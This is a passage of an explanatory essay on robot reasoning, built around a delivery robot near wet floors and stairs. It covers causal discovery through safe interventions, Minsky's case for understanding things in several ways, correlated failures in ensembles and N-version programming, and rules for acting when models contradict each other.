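Correcting the drivers' log for wetness is right only if wetness affects speed and not the other way round. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have to find out which of two variables affects the other. It needs to list the causal graphs that could have produced its data, and then take an action whose result would depend on which graph is correct.

### Graphs that fit the same data

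Suppose the delivery robot has a moisture sensor and always drives fast. Half the floors are wet. Its camera records a shine on 90 per cent of the wet floors and 20 per cent of the dry ones, and the robot slips on 40 per cent of the wet floors and 2 per cent of the dry ones. The robot therefore slips on 33 per cent of shiny floors and only 6 per cent of dull ones, which makes shine look dangerous, even though shiny and dull floors are equally slippery when both are wet or both are dry.

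Three variables can form 25 different graphs without loops. Only three of these produce the pattern in the log, provided that the variables have no hidden common cause and no two effects cancel exactly. Together they form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that further observation can't tell apart, however long the log. They do differ in what they predict if somebody wets the floor with a mop:

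| Graph | Mopped floors that shine | Fast runs on mopped floors that slip |
|---|---|---|
| shine ← water → slip | 90% | 40% |
| shine → water → slip | 55% | 40% |
| slip → water → shine | 90% | 21% |

Mopping overrides whatever normally determines whether the floor is wet. If shine caused wetness, mopping would not affect shine, and the share of shiny floors would stay at its usual 55 per cent. Likewise, if slipping caused wetness, say because the robot spilled its cargo, the slip rate would stay at 21 per cent. Suppose that nine of ten mopped floors are shiny. That result is about 19 times more probable if water causes shine than if shine causes water, so this one kind of intervention largely settles the direction of causation between them.

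The intervention must change only the variable being tested. To test whether shine causes slips, the robot could switch on a lamp that makes the floor look shiny. Floor polish would be a bad choice because it also changes the grip, so the robot might slip more even if shine had no effect.

### Choosing the next test

With many variables, the robot can't try everything. One common rule is to pick the test a that is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the graph G:

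$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left( H(G) - \mathbb{E}_o\left[ H(G \mid o, do(a)) \right] \right).$$

Here o is the result of the test, and H is entropy in bits. If the three graphs are equally likely, H(G) is 1.58 bits. One fast run over a mopped floor removes 0.14 bits on average, and shining the lamp on a floor and reading the moisture sensor removes 0.07. The rule therefore favours the mopped-floor test, although the robot would need many runs to be sure which graph is right.

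Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, use a simpler rule. Their algorithm first tests observed data for independence, which leaves some arrows without a direction. It then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected arrows. In the corridor, it would intervene on wetness, which has two undirected arrows, while shine and slipping have one each.

Researchers tested whether interventions help an algorithm learn causal structure in a simulated scene with seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light. After 1,800 extra records from interventions, the algorithm recovered the true graph. With the same number of extra observations, it still couldn't determine the direction of six arrows. However, targeting those arrows needed no fewer records than intervening on each variable in turn. These results come from only three training runs, but the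 advantage of intervening agrees with the theory that observation alone can't always determine an arrow's direction. In a wider comparison across eight simulated tasks, the recovered graph was correct on two and had between four and nine errors on the others.

### When the informative test is dangerous

A fast run over a mopped floor removes 0.14 bits of the robot's uncertainty, but the robot can remove 0.11 of those bits by looking at the floor from a standstill. The other 0.03 bits come from slips, which show whether water reduces grip. This is the causal link that matters near a stairwell, and the direct way to test it is to drive fast on a wet floor.

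The rule for plausible models can also apply to this choice. The robot would run a test only if the expected harm stayed within its budget under every graph it has not ruled out. Two of the three graphs predict that it will slip on 40 per cent of its fast runs over mopped floors, so under any strict budget it would have to find another way.

A gentler version of the same test may be enough. The robot could brake from 0.5 m/s on a mopped patch far from the stairs, with a sixteenth of the energy it has at 2 m/s. It would slide 6 cm if water lowers μ to 0.2 and 2 cm if μ stays at 0.6. If single stops scatter by 3 cm, averaging eight stops reduces the error to about 1 cm, which is enough to show the difference. The slower test needs more stops, since a single stop at 2 m/s would show the difference. It can also miss an effect that appears only at higher speeds, as when a car's tyres grip a wet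 road in town but float on the water on a motorway.

A robot can rule out some causal graphs from the order of events, without running a test. If the sensor reads the floor before the robot drives onto it, a later slip can't have caused the wetness, which rules out the graph in which slipping comes first. The two remaining graphs differ only in the role of shine, which the robot can check while standing still. It can then identify the whole graph without driving fast on a mopped floor, but only if its assumption about hidden causes holds.

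Cannizzaro builds physical knowledge into the model. In the thesis's block-stacking experiments, the robot must predict whether a tower will stand and decide where to put the next block. Its causal model uses a physics simulator and accounts for errors in locating and placing blocks, so the robot can compare candidate positions without knocking anything over. *COBRA-PPM* (2024) describes the same system. Cannizzaro tested it mainly in a detailed simulator and also demonstrated it on a real robot. The planner designed to handle hidden confounders, which *CAR-DESPOT* (2023) also presents, was tested on a small artificial grid.

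Human demonstrations can supply the dangerous cases. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), which doesn't use causal graphs, assumes a small set of demonstrations that contain information about safety violations. Ordinary demonstrations have the same weakness as the drivers' log when used to find causes. To avoid it, an engineer would have to choose the speed at random on both wet and dry floors, in a padded area.

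### Learning the graph in a simulator

A robot can also do its risky learning in simulation and use only the result in the real building. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot used a causal network from simulation to predict whether an action would fail and to choose a correction.

In *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) learned a causal model for a wheeled robot that moves among people. They recorded an hour of simulated driving in each of two conference scenes, a poster session and a buffet. From these recordings, an algorithm inferred that time and place affect crowding, that crowding and obstacles affect the robot's speed, and that speed affects battery use. The robot did not choose interventions to find these causal links.

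The researchers then kept the graph's arrows and re-estimated only the probabilities, using two minutes of observation per scene with 20 volunteers. They estimate that learning the graph from scratch in the real building would have taken about two hours of recording.

In the real tests, the robot had to drive past the volunteers to a goal. A standard planner that took the shortest path got stuck in the crowd and reached 3 of 9 waypoints in the first scene and 2 of 6 in the second. The robot with the causal model took longer routes and reached all 10 of its waypoints in the first scene and all 9 in the second. It also generally stayed more than 3.6 m from the centres of the groups, although people at the edge of a group could have been closer to it.

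This is useful evidence that a robot can use a causal graph from a simulator in a real building, but weaker evidence that causal reasoning helps. There were few real runs, and the planner used for comparison in them did not forecast crowding. In the causal model, nothing affects the time of day, so setting the time and observing it give the same forecast. Averaging past crowding at each place and time would have given that forecast too.

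The causal calculation does matter for battery use, because obstacles affect both speed and consumption. In simulation, Castri and colleagues compared predictions with actual consumption at five levels of obstacle frequency, with 50 trips at each. At every level, the prediction for setting a speed was more accurate than the prediction for observing it.

Because the robot keeps the simulator's arrows, new observations can correct a probability but can't add an arrow that the simulator lacked. If the simulated corridor never had a wet floor, watching the real one for two minutes wouldn't add wetness to the graph. Castri and colleagues say that the robot would have to relearn the structure if an unmodelled factor such as battery temperature became important, or if people began to block the robot deliberately.

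### Removing one item at a time in Minecraft

A game allows much cleaner experiments. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) built an agent that learns which items a Minecraft player needs to make other items, such as planks and sticks for a wooden pickaxe. They replaced the action names with letters so the agent couldn't guess from a name what an action did.

To study an action, the agent starts a new game with every item it has found so far, performs the action and records what it gains and loses. A language model proposes causes and effects from several such records. The agent then tests each proposed cause by restarting the game without that item and repeating the action. If the product never appears, the item was necessary, and the agent keeps the arrow from the item to the product in the causal graph. If the product appears even once, the agent deletes the arrow.

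The final graph differed from the correct one by 2 arrows on average, give or take 2, while an empty graph would have had 32 errors. The interventions account for only part of this accuracy, because Yu and Lu also used the order of events and analysed one action at a time. When they gave the same two aids to other language-model agents, which had no built-in interventions, those agents made 4 or 5 errors. Without the aids, ADAM made 19 errors.

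ADAM found a diamond in all three trials, taking 68 steps on average. The strongest competitor, a version of the agent Voyager, succeeded in two of three trials and needed 75 steps. The reported 2.2-fold speedup comes from running copies of the game in parallel, which cut ADAM's average to 34 steps. ADAM's advantage was clearest after the researchers changed the recipes. It still reached diamonds, while the other agents, whose language models had learned the normal recipes, got no further than raw iron.

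A robot can't return its building to an earlier state and rerun events with one thing missing. Removing a cause to see whether the effect still happens also fails as a test when either of two causes is enough by itself. Suppose water and fresh wax can each make the robot slip. On a wet, waxed floor, the robot can still slip on the wax after somebody dries the floor, or on the water after somebody strips the wax. The deletion rule would then remove both arrows from the robot's causal model, and the robot would wrongly conclude that neither water nor wax makes it slip.

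### Targeted interventions in a simulated kitchen

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents*, Mercier (2025) tested whether choosing interventions helps language-model agents explore. A surgical intervention changes one causal mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. For example, turning on the stove before putting an egg in the pan changes what happens to the egg without affecting the microwave.

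The thesis compares four agents in a simulated kitchen. Voyager sets itself tasks and stores successful programs as skills. Mindforge adds memory and explicit beliefs. Predforge is Mindforge with a causal world model, BISCUIT, that predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. Causalforge uses the same model to search for surgical interventions and carries out the first one it finds. The score counts new skills and new items, with more points for items that need several steps.

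Over 20 runs, Voyager and Predforge had exploration scores of about 22, Mindforge just under 19, and Causalforge, which chose interventions, about 17.5. Predictions seem to have helped Predforge explore more than Mindforge, but Voyager did as well as Predforge without a causal model.

Causalforge detected 59 per cent of the opportunities for an intervention, all of two types: putting the egg in the pan and opening or closing the microwave door. It missed others because BISCUIT predicted them wrongly. For instance, BISCUIT predicted that the microwave would end up closed and running even if its door had been open. It also predicted that an egg would cook on a stove that was off. Causalforge treated this as a real intervention and usually carried it out before the genuine one.

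The set-up also put interventions at a disadvantage, because each one took a step and skills that didn't serve the current task earned no points. More importantly, Mercier didn't update BISCUIT with the results, so the agent used steps on experiments that didn't improve its model. The thesis shows that interventions can be useless when they are chosen using an unreliable model, but it doesn't test whether they would help an agent that learns from them.

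### Safety during the experiments

None of these systems has been shown to learn a causal graph while staying within a safety limit. Ding and colleagues, Yu and Lu, and Mercier worked only in simulation or games and reported no measure of safety during learning. Castri and colleagues measured distances to people, but only after they had stopped updating the model.

Studies of safe reinforcement learning count violations during training, but usually don't use a causal graph. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces many violations to agents that underestimate future costs. Its method stores unsafe states from earlier in training and adds a cost near them. This reduces violations but doesn't identify what made those states unsafe.

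### Obstacles on a physical robot

Gupta and colleagues warned that a camera supplies pixels rather than variables such as wetness. Ding and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training their image model on labelled examples, so each number the algorithm receives is already matched to a particular domino.

More accurate readings don't guarantee better predictions. In the domino scene, retraining the model that reads the images gave a lower average reading error than the calibration method (0.0114 against 0.0129), but about twice the error in predicting the effects of interventions (0.0100 against 0.0050).

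Mercier found a similar weakness in BISCUIT, which learns its variables from images. When the model compressed and reconstructed a picture without predicting anything, a stove that was on in the original could appear off in the reconstruction. The reconstructions were hardly closer to the true images than the predictions were. Much of the error therefore arose before the model predicted the effect of any action.

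Hidden confounders are still a problem for robots that can intervene. Mopping floors at random breaks the link between wetness and its usual causes. But the algorithm of Ding and colleagues first uses observations to choose which variables to connect, and it assumes that they have no hidden common cause. If a soap film makes some dry floors both shiny and slippery, the algorithm would connect shine to slipping, but tests with the lamp would show no effect. The algorithm could leave the connection undirected, but it has no variable for soap.

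Feedback is another difficulty, because a causal graph without loops can't represent it directly. For example, driving fast makes the robot slip, and slipping makes its controller slow down. Engineers can avoid the loop by treating speed now and speed a moment later as separate variables, as BISCUIT does. This works only if the robot records its state faster than the loop runs. If the controller reacts within a hundredth of a second but the log has one entry every tenth of a second, cause and effect appear in the same entry.

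A wrong causal graph can also be worse than one that leaves the direction of an arrow undecided. Suppose the drivers' log does record wetness, but the robot wrongly concludes that speed affects wetness, perhaps by assuming that a slow robot leaks more water onto the floor. It then sees no reason to correct for wetness and drives fast everywhere, just as it would without the record. It also has no reason to test whether speed affects wetness, because it considers the question settled.

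A robot that keeps both graphs would make a better choice. Its worst-case slip rate is 21 per cent for fast driving and 9.1 per cent for slow driving, so it drives slowly until a safe test distinguishes between the graphs. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) describes a related method, which learns a distribution over causal structures and uses it in planning. As with any plausible set, the set of graphs must include the correct one, which is impossible if the robot has no variable for soap.

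## Understanding a thing in more than one way

A robot whose causal graphs have no variable for soap can't fix them by analysing more of the same data. It might still notice the soap if it could judge the floor another way, such as by tapping its brakes and measuring how quickly it slows down. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued more generally in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000) that a person who understands something in only one way hardly understands it at all, because that person has no alternative when that way fails.

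Minsky thought that ordinary programming practice goes against this principle. Programmers look for the best way to represent a problem and the best procedure for solving it, and end up with a program that does one job and gets stuck when anything unexpected happens. He proposed giving a machine several descriptions of each thing, so that it can switch when one fails. A robot with this kind of multi-model understanding holds different kinds of models of the same thing, and can use one to check or replace another.

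### Ways to judge a distance

Minsky (2005), in *Resourcefulness*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, uses the example of how people judge distance. Someone who sees a cup can compare it with the size of their own hand, and if they have seen it before, they may simply remember where it is. Each clue has its own weaknesses:

| Clue to distance | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Known size of the object | the object has an unusual size, like a toy or a model |
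| Height in the field of view | the ground isn't level |
| Fine texture or haze | often neither is visible |
| Focus of the eye | the object is far away |
| Difference between the two eyes' images | some people can't compare the images |
| Memory of where the object was | somebody has moved it |

Minsky argues that two or three of these ways of judging distance would not be enough, because each can fail in many ways. He writes that people judge distances hundreds of times in almost every waking minute, yet hardly ever fall down the stairs.

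The example also shows a limit of the principle. Nearly all these clues depend on sight, so they fail together in the dark, leaving only memory. None of them measures grip either, so someone who knows exactly how far away the stairs are can still slip on a wet floor.

### Switching without starting over

Having several descriptions of a thing is of little use if a machine has to start over whenever it switches between them. Minsky proposes linking the matching parts of different descriptions in what he calls a panalogy, short for "parallel analogy". *Common Sense*, another draft chapter (Minsky, 2005), illustrates this with the sentence "Charles gave Joan the book". Physically, the book moves from his hand to hers. In terms of ownership, Joan gains permission to use it, and socially, Charles may be trying to please her. Charles, Joan and the book have matching places in all three descriptions,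 so a reader can switch between them without working out again who did what.

Something also has to trigger the switch from one way of thinking to another. In Minsky's account, processes called critics do this when they detect that the current way is failing. His 2000 article adds that how a method fails is a clue to what to try next.

The delivery robot could have four ways to judge whether it can stop before the stairs:

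| Way | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Braking formula, v²/(2μg) | a value for μ | the value is wrong |
| Network trained on past stops | practice at similar speeds | the speed is new |
| Map of floor surfaces | a recent survey | somebody has waxed the floor since |
| Rule: crawl near a wet-floor sign | a sign in view | the cleaner forgot the sign |

An engineer would link them by connecting each one to the same few quantities, such as the robot's speed, the position of the edge and the stopping distance. A critic could then compare every real stop with the predictions. If the robot slides further than the formula predicts, its value of μ is probably wrong. If the map places the robot inside a wall, the fault is in its position estimate, and changing μ won't help.

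Minsky also suggests choosing a kind of model by how many causes a phenomenon has and how large their effects are. Logical or symbolic reasoning suits a few causes with large effects, while statistics and neural networks suit many causes with small effects. Friction is a single cause with a large effect on the robot's stopping distance, so a formula handles it well. The remaining variation comes from many small causes, such as dust and wheel bounce, whose effects are easier to learn from data. If many causes have large effects, most methods fail, and the best hope is to describe the problem differently.

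Minsky presents panalogies as a guess about how brains might work, so the case for using them in robots needs other evidence.

### One mechanism or many

In the 1980s, some AI researchers hoped to express all knowledge as rules, and others to learn it all with neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) argued that both groups were making the same mistake by looking for a universal mechanism. Even if one mechanism plays a part in every kind of thinking, it doesn't explain how the kinds differ, just as knowing how life began doesn't tell a biologist what a tiger looks like.

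Papert preferred to ask what a mechanism is good for. A small perceptron, the simple type of neural network he and Minsky had studied, can easily tell triangles from squares. But only a very large one can tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several separate parts.

He also warned that neural networks scale badly, but today's learned world models are vastly larger than the networks of 1988 and do far more. Their success weakens his case against a universal mechanism, although his question about which tasks suit which mechanism still applies to a robot that has to extrapolate from a few slow stops.

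In *The Principle of Multiple Knowledge*, Gams and Križman (1991) made a similar idea testable by proposing that several knowledge bases generally perform better than one, as long as they cooperate reasonably well. *In memory of Marvin Minsky* (Gams, 2016) credits Minsky's saying as an influence on this principle.

In a simulation, up to 30 methods classified cases independently, and each was right half the time. Each answer came with a confidence level, and the system used the answer with the highest confidence. In one set of runs, where confidence was only weakly related to being right, accuracy rose from 50.1 per cent with one method to 54.5 with five and 55.7 with 30.

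The gain was small because the system had little basis for choosing. With such weak confidence reports, picking the most confident method is right only about 55 per cent of the time, even when there are many methods to choose from. If right answers had always come with higher confidence than wrong ones, five methods would have reached 97 per cent, because the system would have failed only when all five were wrong. Alternatives are therefore much more useful to a robot that can tell which of them is failing, and Minsky says little about how to build critics that can tell.

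Gams and Križman combined an AI method with a statistical one to diagnose patients from two sets of medical records, with 150 and 339 cases. The combination was typically about 1 percentage point more accurate than the next best system. It came first in 161 of 164 comparisons, each averaged over ten tests, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In *Weak intelligence*, Gams (2001) later claimed that multiple knowledge separates intelligent from nonintelligent thinking, which is far more than this result can support.

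### Five models of one kind or two of different kinds

An ensemble also provides several predictions, but its members are models of one kind that learn from much the same data, so they tend to make the same errors. Suppose M estimates each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is then M terms of σ² plus M(M − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of their average:

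$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

More members shrink only the second term. With a high correlation, even a very large ensemble is hardly better than a single model:

| Estimates averaged | Correlation ρ | Share of the variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 80.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |

Two uncorrelated ways of estimating a distance are therefore better than fifty highly correlated ones, provided they are all equally good. If the second way has twice the standard deviation of the first, a plain average of the two has 1.25 times the variance of the first alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.8 times, but requires knowing the variances.

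Minsky wanted machines to switch between descriptions rather than average them, and for switching it matters more whether one model can reveal another's error. On the slippery floor, the ensemble of straight lines described earlier predicts a stopping distance of about 0.63 m from 2 m/s, and its members differ by only about 2 cm. The braking formula, fitted to the same slow practice stops, gives μ = 0.2 and a distance of 1.02 m. The 39 cm difference between the two kinds of model is a clear sign of a problem that the small spread within the ensemble hardly shows.

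The formula can also be the one that is wrong. It treats μ as constant, and if a film of water makes the floor more slippery at high speed, a network trained on fast stops will predict better. (Deciding which model to believe in such a conflict is a separate problem.)

Experiments with the chemistry robot that Jones and colleagues built give some support for mixing different kinds of controller. In its pick-and-place task, adding a backup controller with hand-written rules raised the success rate far more than adding nine extra learned policies did. But the hand-written controller might succeed just as often by itself, only more slowly, so the result doesn't establish that the mixture is more reliable.

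### Surprise as a critic

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) built something close to one of Minsky's critics. Their agents use a Dreamer-type world model and receive several kinds of sensor data, or several versions of the same data, such as a camera image and a map derived from it. The researchers avoided relying on identical spare sensors because the conditions that corrupt one would corrupt them all.

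At each step, the model predicts the latent state z from its history h, and then estimates z again with the help of the new sensor data x. The surprise is the divergence between the two results:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \Vert\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\right].$$

If both are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and with means $m_q$ and $m_p$, this equals $(m_q - m_p)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Suppose the delivery robot predicts that it is 3.00 m from the edge, with σ = 5 cm. The surprise is 0.08 if data from one sensor moves the estimate to 3.02 m, and 32 if data from another moves it to 3.40 m. The agent looks for the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. To prepare the model for this, the researchers switched off random sensors during training.

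The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator and in a set of simulated robot tasks. They corrupted the sensor data with glare, delays, blocked views and other noise, but always left at least one sensor intact. In the robot tasks, the method was consistently the most robust of those they compared. In the driving simulator, the agent could still identify useful sensors and earn high rewards when up to five were disturbed at once. The researchers present these results as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

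A second version is for agents with a single sensor. It rejects images that look too corrupted to clean up and relies on the model's own predictions until a usable image arrives. The researchers also applied this approach to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a model that generates video, using a scene of a robot pouring. They gave it input video with noise at a proportion of 75 per cent and scored the quality of its output:

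| Corruption | Normal model | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Colour fringes | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Random noise | 0.767 | 0.810 |
| Glare | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| Jitter | 0.719 | 0.812 |
| Blocked view | 0.787 | 0.810 |
| Average | 0.755 | 0.810 |

The average improved by about 7 per cent. The score combines measures such as consistency and smoothness, so it is weak evidence of whether a robot that planned with these videos would act safely.

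A robot also can't use surprise to tell a broken sensor from a real change in the world. If somebody has just spilled a drink and only the camera picks up the puddle, the camera's input conflicts with the model's expectations, and the robot would tend to ignore the one sensor that was right. Because the corruption in these experiments was artificial, a surprising input was usually a bad one. All the sensors also feed the same world model, so there is no second model to check it against.

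### Programs that fail together

If two ways of judging the floor each fail once in 1,000 approaches, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million approaches. N-version programming relies on the same arithmetic. Separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the output.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. Six programs never failed on the million tests, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of them.

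Nonetheless, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the failures had been independent. The correlation was far stronger for one pair of programs. One program, from the first university, failed on 2,297 tests, and the other, from the second, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

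About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer compares numbers with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

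*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed on the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages gave almost no protection against joint failures. Shape of Code counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs, 424 among the Python programs and 424 among the Rust programs, so on nearly every test that several programs failed, several failed in each language.

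The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who wrote the final version of that specification, had attributed the shared faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. If either explanation is right, we should expect people or machines working separately to make mistakes in the same places.

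Voting still reduced failures by a factor of three. Ron and colleagues found that groups of three programs failed on an average of 131 of the million tests, compared with 387 for a single program, and that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on fewer than one test, a reduction by a factor of more than a thousand.

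Knight and Leveson reject calculations of N-version programming's reliability that assume the versions fail independently, but they don't reject the technique itself. Their later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describes the experiment as a test of that one assumption.

Engineers can't easily verify independence for a real system either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The delivery robot has the same problem at a smaller scale. It would need about three million approaches without a joint failure, or about 82 years at 100 approaches a day, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its two ways of judging the floor fail together less than once in a million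 approaches.

These experiments don't test Minsky's principle directly, because all the programs solved the same problem from the same document. A braking formula and a map of floor surfaces differ more than two Pascal programs do. Still, separate development doesn't make failures independent in robots either, and models that look very different can share an assumption. If the engineers who chose μ and the engineers who collected the practice stops all worked on dry floors, both the formula and the network will be wrong on a wet one.

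### Common-mode failure in the corridor

In a common-mode failure, several supposedly independent models or sensors fail at once for the same reason. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They also cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe.

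Even if two ways of understanding an object rarely fail from the same cause, those shared causes can account for most of the risk that both fail together. Suppose each way fails once in every 1,000 times the robot approaches the object, and one failure in ten has a cause that affects both. They then fail together about once in 10,000 approaches, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Removing every other fault from both would hardly change that figure.

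The spilled drink is a common-mode failure for all four of the robot's ways of judging how well it can stop. The formula uses too high a value of μ, the network learned from dry floors, the map is out of date, and nobody has put up a sign. A fifth model built from the same information would fail too. The robot needs a way to detect the water itself, such as a moisture sensor ahead of its front wheels.

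A shared input can be harder to notice than a shared assumption. Many wheeled robots calculate their speed from how fast their wheels turn. If the brakes lock the wheels on a slippery floor, the calculated speed is zero while the robot is still sliding towards the stairs. The formula and the network would then both predict that the robot needs no further distance to stop. Their agreement would not be evidence that the prediction is right, because both received the same wrong speed.

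Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. For the robot, engineers could trace each model's inputs, training data and assumptions back to their sources and check which sources the models share. A camera that tracks the floor's motion would give the robot a measure of speed that doesn't depend on its wheels. This search finds only the shared causes that somebody thinks of, so it can't prove that no others exist.

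### The cost of another model

More models need more computation. If the robot runs its four models one after another and each takes 30 ms, it travels 24 cm at 2 m/s before it has all the answers. Running them at the same time requires more hardware and power. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of sources, since ten sensors can form 1,023 sets. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which they report performs about as well as trying every combination.

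Someone also has to build and maintain each model. Shape of Code puts the cost of N independent programs at about N times the cost of one. AI coding agents have made programs much cheaper, but they have not made it cheaper to survey a building's floors or record hundreds of practice stops.

Models of different kinds also need translation. The map might contain the entry "polished stone", while the formula needs a number for μ, so an engineer has to write a table that converts one to the other. If the table gives polished stone a μ of 0.4 and the real value is 0.2, the robot falls even though its map is correct. The same table can create a new common-mode failure if engineers also use it in the simulator that trains the network, because the formula and the network will then both contain its error.

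A robot with more ways to detect danger will also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of the four ways wrongly warns of a fall on 2 per cent of safe approaches, and these errors are independent. A robot that stops whenever any of them warns will stop needlessly on 7.8 per cent of safe approaches. If it stops only when all four warn, false alarms almost disappear, but the robot can drive over an edge if any one of them fails to detect it.

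## Acting when the models contradict one another

Suppose the delivery robot's building map lists the floor before the stairs as dry vinyl, with a friction coefficient μ of 0.6, but its camera detects water, which would lower μ to 0.2. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 0.8 m from the stairs, it could stop in time on the dry floor but not on the wet one. It needs a rule for acting on contradictory predictions, and the obvious rules disagree about what it should do.

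### Rules for settling a conflict

The robot could average the predictions, weighted by the probability that each source is right. Averaging stopping distances hides the danger, as it did on the floor that is wet one time in ten. Averaging the harm works better. Suppose the robot gives the map a 90 per cent chance of being right, a fall is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, and the fast approach saves 5 seconds. The robot then expects to lose 95 seconds by driving fast, so it slows down. It would drive fast only if it put the chance of a wet floor below 0.5 per cent, so its safety depends on getting a small probability right.

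A worst-case rule does not use the probabilities. It keeps the robot to the wet-floor limit of 1.77 m/s, so whenever the map is right, the robot travels more slowly than it needs to.

When its models disagree, a robot could instead trust the one with the better record in similar situations. For example, its map may have been right on 95 per cent of all days but on only 20 per cent of evenings when the cleaners had just left. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) describes a statistical method that learns where each model predicts better and weights the models accordingly. The method needs enough past cases of each kind of situation, and there are none for a new sort of spill.

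A robot that acts only where its models agree can hardly move if it requires both to predict the same stopping distance, because the predictions already differ by 4 cm at 0.5 m/s. If it requires only that both predict a safe stop, its speed limit is again 1.77 m/s. This weaker rule still differs from the worst-case rule when no action is safe under both models. At 2 m/s and 0.8 m from the edge, a worst-case planner would brake fully to reduce the speed of the fall, while the agreement rule does not select any action.

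A person who can see the floor might resolve the contradiction immediately, but the robot has to ask early enough to slow down or stop while it waits for an answer.

### A brake test that separates the models

The robot can also test which model is right. Braking from 1 m/s with 3 m to spare, it would stop in 8.5 cm if μ is 0.6 and in 25.5 cm if μ is 0.2, so the test is safe either way. If stopping distances have a standard deviation of 3 cm, choosing the model whose prediction is closer to the measured distance gives the wrong answer about once in 400 tests.

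The general rule is to choose, among the actions that are safe under every plausible model, the one whose outcome the models most disagree about. Disagreement has to be large compared with the noise, so the usual measure is the information the robot expects to gain about which model is right:

$$I(a) = H(o \mid a) - \sum_k p_k\, H(o \mid M_k, a).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of model $M_k$, o is the outcome of action a, and H is again entropy. As in Plan2Explore, the gain is the total uncertainty about the outcome minus the part due to noise. The idea goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, and it is equivalent to the entropy rule for choosing between causal graphs. For two equally likely values of μ, the most the robot can learn is 1 bit:

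| Speed of the test | Stop if μ = 0.6 | Stop if μ = 0.2 | Expected information | Lowest μ that still stops within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.5 cm | 1.6 cm | 0.02 bits | 0.001 |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 cm | 6 cm | 0.29 bits | 0.004 |
| 1 m/s | 8.5 cm | 25.5 cm | 0.99 bits | 0.017 |
| 2 m/s | 34 cm | 102 cm | 1.00 bits | 0.068 |

A robot that maximised information alone would choose the test at 2 m/s, which yields an extra hundredth of a bit. The slower test is better because it leaves more room if neither model is right. It is safe on any floor with μ above 0.017, and even the spilled drink is well above that.

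As with any brake test, the result doesn't cover a puddle that begins two metres further on.

### Reasoning from contradictory statements

Some robots also store knowledge as statements and use logic to draw conclusions from them. Contradictions are more dangerous there, because in classical logic a single one makes every statement provable. Suppose a robot holds both "the floor is dry" and "the floor is not dry". From the first statement it can infer "the floor is dry or the stairs are safe to drive down", since an "or" statement is true if either part is true. The second statement rules out "the floor is dry", so the robot can conclude that the stairs are safe to drive down, and it could prove that they are not safe in the same way.

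A truth-maintenance system limits the damage from a contradiction by recording what each conclusion depends on. In the corridor, "μ is 0.6" depends on the assumption that the map is up to date, and "μ is 0.2" depends on the assumption that the camera works. When the two conclusions conflict, the system traces them back to these assumptions and marks the pair as incompatible. If the robot then drops the assumption about the map, it also drops every conclusion that depended on that assumption, such as its planned arrival time. It keeps the position of the stairs, which it measured with a laser. The system does not determine which assumption to drop, so the robot still needs one of the rules above or a test.

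Another approach keeps all the statements but reasons only from maximal consistent subsets. These are sets of statements that don't contradict one another and to which no further statement can be added without a contradiction. Let the robot hold four statements:

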